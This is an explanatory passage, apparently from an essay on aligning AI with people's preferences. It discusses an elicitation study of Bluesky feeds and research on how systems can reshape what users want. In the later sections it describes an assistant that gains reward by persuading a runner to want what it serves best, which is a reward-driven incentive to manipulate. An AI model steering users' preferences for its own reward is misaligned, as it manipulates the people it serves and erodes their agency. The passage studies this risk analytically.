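People may also need help to say what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 people describe the feed they wanted on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, its topics, and what made a post useful or unwelcome. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one based on their original description, 29% preferred the original, and 23% were neutral. Another group revised their descriptions using similar written instructions instead of an interview, and their preferences split almost evenly.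 This is good evidence that the interview helped people describe what they wanted, but the study again measures success by which of two options people preferred.

### When the system changes what people want

The methods so far treat the runner's values as existing before she uses the system. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people also form their preferences by interacting with such systems. They cite psychological research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak. A runner who could barely choose between two playlists may like the fast one better just because she picked it, and a system that learns from her choice will then offer her more playlists like it.

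Kanwal and Tran distinguish layers of preference, from passing wants and practical goals to a person's identity and abstract values. A year of songs about never giving up might first change what the runner feels like hearing, and later whether she thinks of herself as someone who runs through pain. They accept some influence of this kind, as when schools try to teach fairness or health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking, but they want people to be able to endorse the changes on reflection, with accurate beliefs and without manipulation. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how much AI assistants change anyone's values.

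A later version of the paper, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), points out that if the only aim is to satisfy the preferences people express, a system that respects their agency looks the same as one that succeeds by changing what they want.

A system could have an incentive to do this even if nobody intended it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant that can adapt to each request but aims for the highest total reward across all of them. Suppose its playlists earn an average of 9 points when the runner wants to run and 6 when she wants to stretch, because good stretching music is harder to find. It would gain 3 points each time it persuaded her to run instead. An assistant that aimed only for the highest reward on the current request wouldn't have that incentive. The researchers suggest designing systems with broader aims to have no preference between situations like these, but acknowledge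 that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

Removing the incentive still wouldn't settle which influences are acceptable. Suppose that after a year with the app, the runner knows all the risks and sincerely values running through pain, although a year earlier she would have rejected the idea after careful thought. Going by her current preferences would reward the system for changing them, while going by her old ones would deny that people can legitimately change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept the change if it came from her own exploration and reflection, but not if it came from manipulation. They concede that it isn't obvious how to separate the two, and her playlist choices and ratings could be the same in either case.
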